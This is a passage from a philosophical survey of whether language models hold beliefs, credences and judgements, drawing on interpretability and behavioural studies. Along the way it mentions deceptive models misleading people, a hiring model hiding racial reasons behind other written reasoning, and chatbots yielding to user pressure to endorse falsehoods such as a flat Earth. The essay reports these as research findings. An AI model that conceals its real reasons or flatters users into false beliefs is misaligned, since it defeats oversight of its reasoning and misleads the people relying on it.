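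On a dispositional account, the question of whether a model believes a proposition may have no yes-or-no answer. Slocum and colleagues' model with the false law of gravity, for example, relied on the law in some tasks and rejected it in others. A representationalist would ask whether the law was in the model's belief box, while a dispositionalist can say that the model had some of a believer's dispositions and lacked others, and that there is no further fact about whether it believed the law.

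Interpretationism, the view behind Lederman and Mahowald's argument about "Zib", attributes beliefs and desires to a system on the basis of its behaviour. Its best-known defenders include Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026), Goldstein and Levinstein explain that, on this view, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals. If a robot opens the chest when someone wants the key, an interpreter can say that it aims to fetch the key and believes the key is in the chest. But the same movement fits a robot that wants a coin and believes the coin is in the chest, so the interpreter has to work out beliefs and desires together, from many actions.

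Davidson thought an interpreter must start from a *principle of charity*, the assumption that most of the subject's beliefs are true. Herrmann and Levinstein add that this assumption should cover the right sort of question. Someone interpreting an unknown language would start by assuming that its speakers are usually right about whether it is raining, but could allow for many mistakes about monetary policy. David Lewis proposed that we should also attribute the errors we would have made with the subject's evidence and training. His version works better for the lighthouse, because anyone who had learned to trust the register would also accept 1870. An interpreter can therefore attribute this belief to the model even though the real date is 1860.

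Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations of the world, because some of their states carry information about it, affect the output, support reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent and result from a process of selection. But belief also requires dispositions to act, and they find the evidence that language models have them inconclusive. A model that only produces text has few ways to act, and its output may not be stable enough to count as pursuing goals. They consider the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive.

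In 2025, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever concluded more firmly that language models have beliefs and desires. As Goldstein and Levinstein summarize their argument, models have them because they can answer questions and make suggestions. This argument does not depend on a prior theory of belief. A sceptic can reply that an automated telephone menu also answers questions in some sense, and that part of the dispute is whether chatbots do so in a sense that implies belief.

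### Four standards for a belief-like state

Economists can find out how strongly a person believes something by offering bets. This doesn't work well with a language model, which can't receive the money and may not care about it. On the other hand, researchers can inspect and change every activation in a model, which they can't do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for belief inside the model, and propose four standards that an internal representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

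- Accuracy: it marks mostly true statements as true, on subjects where the model ought to know the answers.
- Coherence: its verdicts are consistent, stay the same when someone rephrases a statement, and extend to combinations such as "A and B".
- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way for different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to write.

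A representation can meet the standard of accuracy but not that of coherence, or the reverse. Azaria and Mitchell's probes were accurate on plain statements but failed on coherence once the test included negations. A state that tracks what is true in a consistent detective novel would be coherent but inaccurate about the real world. Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that neither standard is enough to identify beliefs.

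To illustrate use, they imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should start recommending the newspaper. Such tests are harder to interpret than tests for grammatical number, because the effect of a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. A deceptive model, for example, can use true beliefs to mislead people instead of informing them.

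Uniformity is the least convincing of the four conditions for belief. If a model tracked truth in one way for cities and in another for arithmetic, researchers would find its beliefs harder to read, but it could still have them. Herrmann and Levinstein largely accept this. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement and allow that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, though not a single representation of belief. Differences between truth directions for different subjects are therefore weak evidence that models lack beliefs.

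### Whether a model's beliefs ought to be true and consistent

A state can represent a proposition and affect behaviour without being a belief. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, give the example of someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant. There is nothing wrong with imagining this if it is false, but a belief that one is the head chef is defective if it is false. They use this difference to argue that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs:

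1. A state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness, so that it is defective whenever it is false.
2. Basic training adjusts a model's internal states to predict the training text, so their standard of correctness is how well they help with that.
3. A false representation can help as much as a true one, for example if it is simpler and predicts the text equally well.
4. So none of these states is a belief.

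The argument applies even to a model with an accurate picture of the world, because on this view the accuracy is only a means to predicting text. Hofweber and colleagues think that further training can give a model's states a new standard by rewarding truthful answers. Giving the model a camera might do the same, as might training it on text that people selected for being true, though text that is true by accident wouldn't be enough. They acknowledge that human raters reward answers the raters believe to be true. This is also the weak point in Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument about what training selects for.

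Beliefs are also subject to *coherence norms*, such as the requirement not to believe both a proposition and its negation. A person who believes both is irrational. A toaster has no beliefs to make consistent, so it is neither rational nor irrational, and Hofweber and colleagues call it *arational*. They put models with only basic training in the same category. People learn about a world that contains no contradictions, but these models learn from texts that contradict one another, so there is no reason a model that captures its data well should be consistent.

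If further training has made truth the standard for a model's states, the model should not hold contradictory beliefs, because at least one of them must be false and therefore defective. A chatbot that tells one user that Paris is in France and another that it isn't may then be irrational. Without the further training, the model would only be reproducing a disagreement in its data.

### From token probabilities to credences

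The probabilities that language models calculate are estimates of how a text will continue, not credences. After "The key is in the", a model might give "chest" a probability of only 0.3 because "old" and "wooden" are also likely, so the low number need not reflect doubt that the key is in the chest. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street have argued that, even if language models have credences, the usual ways of measuring credences may not track them.

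Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to get from one kind of probability to the other. They give the model the question "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways in which it could assent, such as "yes", "sure" and "indeed". They do the same for dissent. The model's credence in p is then:

cr(p) = assent ÷ (assent + dissent)

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60, other forms of assent 0.12, all forms of dissent 0.08, and evasive answers 0.20. Its credence is 0.72 ÷ 0.80 = 0.9. Someone who used only the probability of "yes" would understate its credence, because they would count both "sure" and a refusal to answer as doubt. Hofweber and colleagues leave out answers such as "I am quite sure that p", so that researchers can check whether a model's expressions of certainty match its credences.

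The formula guarantees that assent and dissent to one question add up to 1, but the credences in p and in not-p need not. This makes it possible to test whether a model's credences are coherent. However, a model that tends to say yes could get a high credence in both, so a general habit of agreeing can look like belief. Hofweber and colleagues add that the method measures only *revealed* belief and fails for models that have learned to lie.

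### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

A single answer may reflect the wording of the question as much as any belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, therefore tested whether one number could explain a model's answers to many different questions about the same case. They used 500 cases from each of three areas:

- Medicine: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease.
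- A game: whether a certain player in Werewolf, where players try to expose a hidden opponent, is the werewolf.
- Social science: which of two experimental conditions produced the higher average result.

For each case, they gave the model 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the proposition was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. Some of the decisions were equivalent for anyone who wants the best expected result. For example, they might tell the model to act if the probability is above one third, tell it that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offer it a bet that wins two points if the proposition is true and loses one if it is false. With probability p, the bet's expected gain is 2p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above one third.

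Smolin and Wilder assumed that the model has a degree of belief z in each case, and that z affects each decision as follows:

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). The values of α and β depend on the prompt but not on the case. β must be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes the model more likely to act. The researchers estimated these values from one set of cases. In new cases, they inferred z from the answers about probability and used it to predict the decisions. They then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers.

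For the most capable of the nine models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80–95% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and explained about 60–90% of the variation in the answers. They remained accurate for an area or a way of framing the decision that the researchers had left out when estimating the values. Using two numbers for each case instead of one did not detectably improve them. In the best models, predictions based on the answer to one direct question about probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance, so these models' stated confidence is a good guide to their decisions. Less capable models were much less predictable and often treated equivalent decisions differently. For instance, they were more reluctant to act when the decision was framed as a bet.

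For an interpretationist, this is good evidence of belief within a narrow range of tasks. The experiment doesn't address whether any internal state carries the number z, which a representationalist will want to know. A simple formula that calculated a risk of kidney disease and compared it with a threshold would also give consistent answers to all the medical prompts. It is more impressive that the same model gives consistent answers about patients, games and experiments described in ordinary language. But all the decisions were hypothetical and took a single step, so they don't show the long-term pursuit of goals that Goldstein and Levinstein were looking for.

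### Beliefs under pressure

Two beliefs can be equally strong and differ in how easily they give way. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is less stable. They define the stability of a belief P as:

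γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) ÷ (number of statements x)

Here x ranges over every other statement in the test that the model does not disbelieve, Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x, and t is the threshold for belief. If there are 200 such statements and Pr(P | x) is above t for 160 of them, the stability of P is 0.8. The researchers used probes to sort statements into true, false and neither, and set t to the lowest probability of truth among the statements classified as true. To estimate Pr(P | x), they applied a probe to sentences of the form "Given x, P".

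The researchers tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion weights. Beliefs about the locations of cities had a typical stability of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for the uses of medicines and 0.74 for definitions of words. To see whether stability affects behaviour, they paired beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability. They asked each model whether each belief was true, then challenged its answer three times. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's confidence changed more, on average, for the less stable beliefs.

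The effect was small, typically one to three percentage points per challenge. In 24 of the 36 combinations, the 95% confidence interval included zero. It is also unclear what the measure captures, because most of the statements x are about other cities or medicines and give no reason to doubt P. A low score may partly reflect how the probe responds to longer sentences. And stability isn't always good, since a false belief that no evidence could change would get a high score.

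Some beliefs should be especially hard to give up because many others depend on them. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested five candidates: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is not flat, that evolution is real, that the Apollo landings took place and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They say a person normally keeps a core belief even when she can't answer an argument against it.

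The researchers tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. After a model rejected a falsehood, the user pressured it without offering evidence for the falsehood itself. The user appealed to friendship, argued that the model only repeats its training data and so knows nothing, exploited its earlier concessions, and criticized its way of arguing. The researchers counted a failure if, in at least one of five conversations, the model endorsed the falsehood or explicitly suspended judgement.

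Every model failed at some point. The older ones typically gave way within three to eight turns, often after appeals to friendship. Some newer ones resisted them but eventually gave way to arguments about whether they could know anything. Sokol and colleagues take this as evidence that the tested beliefs were not core beliefs under these conditions.

The test is strict, because one failure in five counts the same as five. It also treats a model that doubts whether it can know anything the same as one that asserts that the Earth is flat. Sokol and colleagues do not report how often each happened. They also did not test people in the same way or compare core beliefs with trivial ones. Their account of the procedure is inconsistent, because they write in one place that a conversation stopped once the model gave way and in another that it always continued for 20 turns.

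A model that accepts a false claim may also be only pretending to agree. After GPT-4o had accepted that the Earth is flat, it described the sun as a lamp circling the ceiling of a vast room. The researchers had excluded openly hypothetical answers, but the model could still have been telling a story to please the user. One test would be to ask it, later in the same conversation, what time to call someone in Tokyo. If it still accounted for time zones as usual, that would be some evidence that it had changed what it said about the Earth but not what it relied on to answer other questions.

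### Whose belief it is

If a chatbot states that the Earth is flat while it plays a conspiracy theorist, the belief might belong only to the character. Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that we understand chatbots as playing roles, and illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says that it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If the user asks what the object is and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. An honest human player has one object in mind from the start, but the model need not have chosen any, even though the character claims to have one.

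The other candidates are the model, as defined by its weights, and a single *instance*, which is the model together with the text of one conversation. Chalmers discussed the question in a 2025 paper on what we talk to when we talk to language models, and Smolin and Wilder found a way to measure part of the difference. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each write five separate passages of reasoning about each case, and asked for a probability five times after each passage. The 30 cases gave 750 answers for each model in each area.

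The weights alone do not determine the belief, because answers that followed the same passage were more alike than answers that followed different ones. The choice of passage typically accounted for about half of the variation in the answers about a case. But answers given after one passage still helped to predict those given after another. The instances seem to share a starting point that comes from the weights, and then to diverge as they reason.

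Grace Helton holds that a state is a belief only if the believer can revise it in response to strong evidence against it. This counts against attributing beliefs to a model's weights, which stay fixed in ordinary use. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do adjust to new information within a conversation. They allow that, on Helton's view, a model could have occurrent beliefs in its activations, while the information in its weights would not count as belief.

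A chatbot's beliefs may not all belong to the same thing. A belief about a key that a user has mentioned might belong to one conversation, and a belief about the capital of France to the weights. When the model plays a conspiracy theorist, the character's view of the Moon landings lasts only as long as the role, and the model may rely on the opposite view when it has to calculate something. A claim that "the chatbot" believes something is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the believer is the conversation, the weights or the character.

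### Keeping a log of a machine's thoughts

Chalmers's generalized propositional attitudes broaden the ideas of both a proposition and an attitude. A mouse's internal map of its surroundings isn't built like a sentence, but it can be accurate or inaccurate about where things are, so Chalmers counts it as having the right kind of content. He also thinks researchers may have to replace belief and desire with more precise categories.

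Chalmers proposes *thought logging*, in which a program takes in the facts about an AI system's computations, and relevant facts about its surroundings, and lists the system's attitudes over time. His own example is a chess program. The log records its goal of winning, its credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and its resulting goal of making that move. A log for a household robot might look like this:

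| Entry | Attitude | Proposition | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal | Ana has her key | Ana's request |
| 2 | Belief, credence 0.9 | Ana's key is in the chest | What Ben said |
| 3 | Supposition | The chest is locked | |
| 4 | Belief, credence 0.8 | If the chest is locked, the key in the drawer opens it | Memory |
| 5 | Goal | I try the lid of the chest | Entries 1 and 2 |

Chalmers calls the last column *reason logging*. He also suggests *mechanism logging*, which would record the internal process behind each entry. A complete log is impossible, because a system that believes that the key is in the chest arguably also believes that the key is in the chest or the Moon is made of cheese, and so on without end. The program could instead log only the attitudes active at the time, or search for attitudes in answer to a query. Chalmers expects the project to take decades.

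Existing methods provide only parts of such a log. Causal tracing and probes, including propositional probes, find only what researchers listed in advance.

*Sparse autoencoders*, which don't need such a list, are networks that learn to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a very large set. Researchers then work out what each feature stands for from the texts that activate it. For the robot, the result might be *Ana*, *key*, *chest* and *locked*. Like the list of words from the J-lens, this doesn't show whether the robot believes the chest is locked or is only supposing so. A feature could in principle stand for a whole proposition, but no finite set has a separate feature for every proposition that a system could represent.

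*Chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, is closer to the right format. It consists of sentences, and words such as "suppose", "probably" and "I need to" often indicate the attitude. The experiment with five passages also suggests that this text affects what the model goes on to say. But a model can leave out what influenced it. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a model that interviews job applicants and rejects some of them because of their race while giving other reasons. A log of only this model's written reasoning would record those other reasons instead of race. Herrmann and Levinstein also cite research by Zhou and Joachims that shows how easy it is to justify a model's decisions in ways that don't match how it works.

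*Natural language autoencoders* are a newer approach in which one network describes an activation in words and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The description can be a full sentence about something researchers did not anticipate, and it comes from the activation rather than from the model's written output. A good reconstruction is evidence that the description carries information about the activation, but it doesn't guarantee that the second network uses the words in their ordinary sense or that every detail in the description corresponds to something in the activation.

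To help check the log entry "the robot believes that the key is in the chest", researchers could change "chest" to "drawer", reconstruct the activation from the new description and put it into the robot's network. If the entry was right, the robot should then go to the drawer when Ana asks for her key. If the change only affects its answers when someone asks it to suppose where the key might be, the log should have recorded a supposition.

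## Whether such representations amount to judgement

A log of the kind Chalmers proposes would record whether a robot believes that the key is in the chest or only supposes it. Gottlob Frege drew a related distinction for people. To *grasp* a thought (Frege's term for a proposition) is to have it in mind, as someone wondering whether the key is in the chest does. To *judge* is to recognize that the thought is true, and to *assert* is to make that judgement known. Later philosophers disagreed about what judging adds to grasping a thought. Each of their answers can be used to test whether a database of formulas, a robot that plans with probabilities or a language model makes judgements.

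### The same thought with and without "if"

Frege's best evidence comes from conditionals. Someone who says "If the key is in the chest, the door is locked" has not claimed that the key is in the chest. But the words after "if" must express the same thought as they do on their own, or this argument would not be valid:

1. If the key is in the chest, the door is locked.
2. The key is in the chest.
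3. So the door is locked.

Whatever a speaker adds by asserting the second line is therefore not part of the thought. The speaker can't add it with more words either, because "It is true that the key is in the chest" can also follow "if", and an actor can say it on stage without asserting anything. Frege used a vertical stroke in his logical notation to mark the thoughts he judged to be true.

A database has something like this stroke. It may contain K ("The key is in the chest") only within the conditional "If the key is in the chest, the door is locked", or also on a line of its own. It derives that the door is locked only in the second case. But a formula can have its own line without being accepted. Many theorem-proving programs show that the door is locked by adding the formula "The door is not locked" and deriving a contradiction. The added formula has its own line and is used in the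 same inferences as the others. It differs from an accepted formula because the program discards it afterwards and never acts on it.

A probabilistic planner can also consider a proposition without accepting it. For example, it can calculate how likely the door is to be locked if the key is in the chest, without becoming more confident that the key is there. It is harder to identify anything the planner does as judging. The robot in the corridor ends with a credence of 0.736 that it is on square 4, but it chooses its next move by weighing all the squares, without settling on one.

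A designer could add a rule that the robot accepts every proposition with a credence above 0.95. Suppose the key is in one of 100 boxes, all equally likely. For each box, the robot has a credence of 0.99 that the key is not in it, so it accepts 100 propositions that together imply that the key is in none of them. This contradicts another proposition it accepts, that the key is in one of the boxes. Henry Kyburg described this problem, the lottery paradox, in 1961. The planner treats its observations as settled, since it never reconsiders whether it failed to see the goal. This is the nearest it comes to judging, but its design makes it treat every observation this way.

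A language model that reads "if the key is in the chest" has to represent the thought that the key is there without accepting it. Poulis and colleagues found that the direction separating true statements from false ones changed when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct. This might reflect Frege's distinction between having a thought in mind and assessing it, or it might only show that the model was preparing an answer. For a more direct test, researchers could put "the key is in the chest" in an if clause, in a question and in a plain statement, and look for an internal state that occurs only with the plain statement. If adding this state to the if clause made the model answer that the key is in the chest, the model would be using it to keep track of what a text asserts. This test would not show whether the model itself accepts what the text asserts.

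### Othello, Desdemona and Cassio

Between 1910 and 1913, Bertrand Russell tried to explain judgement without propositions. In Shakespeare's play, Othello wrongly believes that Desdemona loves Cassio. Russell did not want to say that Othello's belief relates him to a single thing, Desdemona's love for Cassio, because no such thing exists. He proposed instead that judging relates Othello to several things at once:

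Judges(Othello, Desdemona, loving, Cassio)

Othello's judgement is true if Desdemona, loving and Cassio also form a fact without him, in which Desdemona loves Cassio. On this theory, the mind brings the parts together in the act of judging, rather than taking an attitude to a proposition that already exists.

The judgement that Desdemona loves Cassio has the same parts as the judgement that Cassio loves Desdemona, so Russell had to explain how they differ. In 1912, he said that judging puts its objects in an order. But putting Desdemona before Cassio does not determine who loves whom without a rule that the first person named is the lover. In 1913, Russell added another object to the judgement, the general form of two things standing in a relation.

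Russell's student Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that a correct theory must show why nobody can judge nonsense. Loving is another item on Russell's list, so nothing stops it from changing places with Desdemona. Othello would then be judging that loving Desdemonas Cassio. Wittgenstein's own example was "this table penholders the book". Russell could have added a premise that the middle item must be a relation, but Wittgenstein thought none should be needed. If someone judges that Desdemona loves Cassio, it should follow at once that either she does or she doesn't. Russell gave up the book he was writing on the subject.

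A database's grammar rules out this kind of nonsense. It accepts In(key, chest) and rejects key(In, chest), because names and predicates are not interchangeable. A program that stored beliefs as bare lists of words would have Russell's problem. The planner meets Wittgenstein's requirement differently. Its propositions are sets of states, and the actual state is either in a given set or outside it, so none of the propositions to which it assigns credence is nonsense.

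The work on binding shows that language models record who fills which role, so they have more than Russell's list, but they still accept any string of words, including "This table penholders the book". A linear probe for truth would also give this sentence a score, because it computes a number from any activation. A high score would not mean that the model had judged the sentence true, so researchers should check how the probe scores nonsense before they treat its output as a sign of judgement. Dies and colleagues, who measured the stability of beliefs, at least gave their probes a third category for statements that are neither true nor false.

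### Propositions as acts of predication

Since about 2010, Peter Hanks and Scott Soames have each revived Russell's idea that an act of the mind holds the parts together, but they have kept propositions. To predicate being locked of a door is to represent the door as locked. On their view, the proposition that the door is locked is the type of act that everyone performs who does this. For machines, this has an awkward consequence:

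1. Propositions are true or false only because acts of predication represent things as being a certain way.
2. Only a subject can perform such an act.
3. So a machine's state has a proposition as its content only if some subject predicates, whether that subject is the machine or a person.

Hanks and Soames disagree about Frege's distinction. Soames thinks predication is neutral. Someone who only imagines that the door is locked still predicates being locked of it, and someone who judges that it is locked also endorses that predication. Hanks thinks predicating already commits the subject to something that can be right or wrong, just as putting a marble in the green pile is right or wrong depending on the marble's colour. He says a word such as "if" cancels the commitment. Critics find this strange because someone who says "if the door is locked" doesn't seem to have made a commitment to cancel.

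Hanks's comparison with sorting fits machines that classify things. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever discuss two imaginary examples. StopSignDetector blinks when shown a photograph of a stop sign, and SmartCredit classifies a loan applicant named Lucie as high risk. As with the frog and the bee, it is unclear what counts as a mistake. A few pieces of tape on a stop sign can keep the detector from blinking, although any person would still see a stop sign. This is an error if the detector sorts pictures by whether they show a stop sign, but not if it sorts them by some other property that separated its training pictures equally well.

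Cappelen and Dever are externalists, so on their account SmartCredit can say that Lucie is high risk, even though nobody could find this content by examining its computations. Externalism helps explain *what* a network predicates, but someone who accepts the second premise will still ask whether the network is a subject that predicates anything.

For a database, Hanks and Soames can trace the content to the designer, who represented the key as being in the chest when writing the formula. The planner is a harder case because its credence of 0.264 that it was west of the goal is the sum of its credences for two squares, and nobody may ever have thought of the robot as west of the goal. Either the planner has no credence in that proposition until somebody interprets the sum, or some contents don't depend on predication.

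Bürger and colleagues found truth directions in language models. An early signal is unaffected by "not", and the model marks the whole statement as true or false only later. If that early signal is a kind of predication, the truth directions would fit Soames's view better than Hanks's.

### Taking premises to support a conclusion

People infer many of their judgements from other judgements. Paul Boghossian argued in 2014 that someone infers a conclusion only if she takes her premises to support it, and draws it because of this. Otherwise, whenever one thought caused another, that would count as inference. In one of his examples, a depressive thinks that he is having a lot of fun, and this causes him to think that there is a lot of suffering in the world, but he has not inferred the second thought from the first.

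This "taking" is difficult to define. If it is a further belief that the premises support the conclusion, it looks like an extra premise. The person must then take the enlarged set of premises to support the conclusion, which adds another premise, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll described this regress in 1895. Boghossian suggested that inferring is following a rule, and that rule-following may have no further explanation. Some critics think the condition is too strict, because small children seem to draw conclusions without any view about whether their premises support them.

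An ordinary database program derives In(key, cellar) because its code applies a rule, without representing the premises as support for it. A *truth maintenance system* also stores, with each derived formula, the formulas it came from. If someone deletes In(key, chest), the program also withdraws In(key, cellar). The planner arguably comes closest to meeting the condition. Its table of how likely each observation is on each square in effect records how strongly each observation supports being on that square, and the planner changes its credences because of those numbers.

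Language models write "so" and "therefore", but the reasons they give may not have produced the answer. One way to test this is to change the model's internal representation of the verdict and see how this affects the written reasons.

### One direction for approval and assent

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) studied judgement in eight models. In their main experiments, they gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 175 statements about values, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and asked whether it supported or opposed each one. They found the direction along which the activations at the last token varied most. In layer 28, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation, and a statement's position along it had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's choice.

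Pushing activations along this direction also made the model classify news headlines as more positive or more negative. It shifted the model's choice between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". For statements about the alphabet, such as "*a* comes before *b*", positions along this direction correlated at 0.995 with positions along a separate direction for truth. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model represents "what is good" and "what is true" on one scale, which they call the valence-assent axis.

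The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. If two directions both separate the true statements about the alphabet from the false ones well, the correlation between positions along them will be close to 1, even if the directions themselves are far apart. Supporting the statement that abortion should be legal is also a way of assenting to it, so it isn't surprising that a direction for support is useful for assent to facts. The results for single words are better evidence of a link with what is good.

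The researchers also asked the model to explain its thinking before it answered, while they pushed its activations towards the wrong verdict. The model often gave false reasons for that verdict. For example, it defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in alphabetical order by writing that *i* comes before *h*. In other cases, its reasons were correct but contradicted its answer. The effect also appeared in open-ended arguments about statements such as "Aliens have visited Earth". With the strongest push towards agreement, 36.7% of the model's arguments were sound, compared with 66.7% with the strongest push towards disagreement.

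A person who reaches a verdict and then looks for reasons has not inferred the verdict from those reasons. The experiment shows that a language model can likewise produce reasons for a verdict that is already fixed. It doesn't show that models usually do this, because the researchers imposed the verdict.

The axis seems to reflect what a model accepts more than what is true. In smaller models, it matched the models' own answers better than the correct ones. Soames thinks that judging adds endorsement to predication, and these results make the axis a reasonable candidate for that endorsement. But nearly all the tasks required a verdict or a rating, so the study provides little evidence about withholding judgement. A position in the middle of the axis could mean that the model has no view, that it finds the evidence evenly balanced or that it thinks nobody can know.

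### Withholding judgement

Jane Friedman argues that suspending judgement is itself an attitude to a question. Someone who has never heard of the key has no belief about where it is, but she hasn't suspended judgement about it. A database that contains neither K nor its negation doesn't distinguish suspended judgement from never having considered the question, unless the designer adds a marker for open questions. A planner's credence of 0.5 is similarly ambiguous because it may come from knowing that a coin is fair or from knowing nothing about the coin. A language model can write that nobody can know the answer, and researchers can check whether it does so when it should.

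Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, gave 12 models questions about whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin toss. A model could answer with a probability, search the web or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal counted every answer with a probability as a commitment. In 40 cases, the share of commitments depended heavily on what else the model saw:

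| Information shown with the question | Commitments |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Two prices | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

In another experiment with 24 events, the models committed in 24.5% of cases with only a small panel. They committed in 37.6% with a real panel and in 36.8% with a panel whose numbers were all false. Their mistake was to treat any panel of this kind as grounds for an answer, not to believe the false numbers, which they could not have detected. Three models, all versions of Claude, accounted for most of the effect, while four never committed and three nearly always did.

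When Aggarwal told the models to decide first whether the question was answerable, they called it unknowable 90% of the time. After calling it unknowable, they committed to an answer in only 4 of 910 cases. This instruction reduced commitments with the full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%, while a similarly long instruction to be thorough reduced them only to 47.6%. The models answered questions such as whether an indicator was above 42.6 almost perfectly, so an inability to read the panels doesn't explain the commitments.

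Aggarwal concludes that the models already judge the question unknowable but don't use this judgement when they decide whether to answer. However, the commitments and the labels come from different runs. The models may have had no view on whether the question was answerable until the instruction made them form one, much as people may have no view on whether 97 is prime until somebody asks. To decide between these explanations, researchers could look for a signal for "unknowable" in the activations during ordinary runs, and test whether strengthening it makes the models decline to answer.

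It is also unclear how much the models endorsed when they committed to an answer. With the full panel, their stated probabilities averaged only 7.7 points from 50%. If Aggarwal had counted only answers at least 15 points from 50% as commitments, the rate would have been 7.5% instead of 54.0%. A model that gives a 55% chance of a rise has hardly judged that the price will rise, even though it has failed to decline the question. The small departures from 50% still made the forecasts worse than always answering 50%.

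The study also suggests that models withhold judgement more reliably when they can write out their reasoning. Aggarwal trained a model with three billion weights on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins and similar things. The trained model made no commitments in the original 40 cases. When the format left no room for reasoning, versions of this model often chose a pointless web search instead of declining, and became much less accurate on answerable questions. The cause isn't certain, because the questions differed as well as the format.

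### Smith on reckoning and judgement

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith used "judgement" for something more demanding than endorsing a proposition. Smith, in *Reckoning and Judgment*, the abstract of a talk, calls the calculation at which computers excel *reckoning*. Judgement, by contrast, is dispassionate deliberative thought based on ethical commitment and responsible action. In his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that AI systems reckon but do not judge. His case can be set out like this:

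1. A system that judges must register objects as objects. It has to distinguish an object from its own representation of it, and from whatever happens to fit a description.
2. It must hold its representations answerable to the world, so that when the two disagree, it changes the representation.
3. The difference between being right and being wrong must matter to the system itself.
4. Current AI systems do none of this, although people can interpret their states as being about things.
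5. So they do not judge.

Drossbucket's *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) quotes an example of Smith's. A user tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in its drive, but someone swaps the stick just before the computer does so, and the file goes to the wrong one. In Smith's view, the computer cannot even represent the difference between the stick the user meant and "the stick in the drive". A robot that patrols past two identical garbage cans has a similar problem when somebody swaps them.

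People often fail to notice a swap too, but they understand that one could have happened. An open-universe program of the kind Russell's group built can also represent this possibility. Given a suitable model, it could assign a probability to the stick having been swapped and check a serial number. Smith could answer that the designer told the program that the world contains sticks. In passages that Melanie Mitchell quotes in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, he says that dividing the world into objects is an achievement of intelligence, which AI has to explain and cannot assume. Mitchell thinks this also counts against language models, because they receive the world already divided up in human writing. But children learn many of their categories from other people's words, so learning from text can't by itself disqualify a model. A robot that also learns from its own cameras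 and movements depends less on categories that people have put into words.

The second premise requires a system to defer to the world. The planner does so in a limited way. Its formula treats a camera reading as fallible evidence about where the robot is, so it distinguishes how things appear from how they are. But if the table of observation probabilities is wrong, the planner cannot detect this unless its designer provides a way. A language model that writes a program, runs it and corrects it after an error also revises what it wrote in response to something outside its own text, which a model that only continues a text does not do. But it still has to interpret the error message correctly.

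Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, deny that language models evaluate claims. They describe text generation as a random walk from word to word, in which plausible wording takes the place of evaluation and nothing internal distinguishes a true continuation from a false one. The description fits the output, but it doesn't explain how the model computes the probabilities for each step. Othello-GPT's output is also a walk from one move to the next, and the network uses an internal representation of the board to choose each move. The experiments on truth directions count more directly against the claim that nothing internal separates true statements from false ones, although they don't show that these directions always guide what a model writes.

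Smith's third premise is the hardest to test. *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* quotes him as saying that nothing matters to computational systems. Mitchell agrees that chatbots have no self for which anything is at stake. Training penalizes errors, but this may only show that errors matter to the developers. *The Human and the Mechanical* (2024) applies Smith's argument to ChatGPT and adds that it lacks the personal preferences and emotions that help people assess whether something is true. It seems doubtful that judgement requires these, because people often judge worse when their preferences affect what they take to be true.

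Judging in Frege's sense probably doesn't require caring either. A bored clerk who records that the key is in the chest has judged that it is there, even if he doesn't care about the key. Smith could reply that the clerk would still care if his records turned out to be wrong, or that the clerk is not an example of good judgement. The second reply would show that Smith is describing an ideal rather than the minimum for taking something to be true. Drossbucket notes that Smith explicitly includes wisdom, prudence and even virtue in judgement. In *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, Pamuk (2023) considers Smith's conception highly idealized and points out that people often fall short of it. Smith could therefore be right that AI systems lack judgement in his sense, even if some of them make judgements in Frege's narrower sense.

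### Whether a chatbot can assert anything

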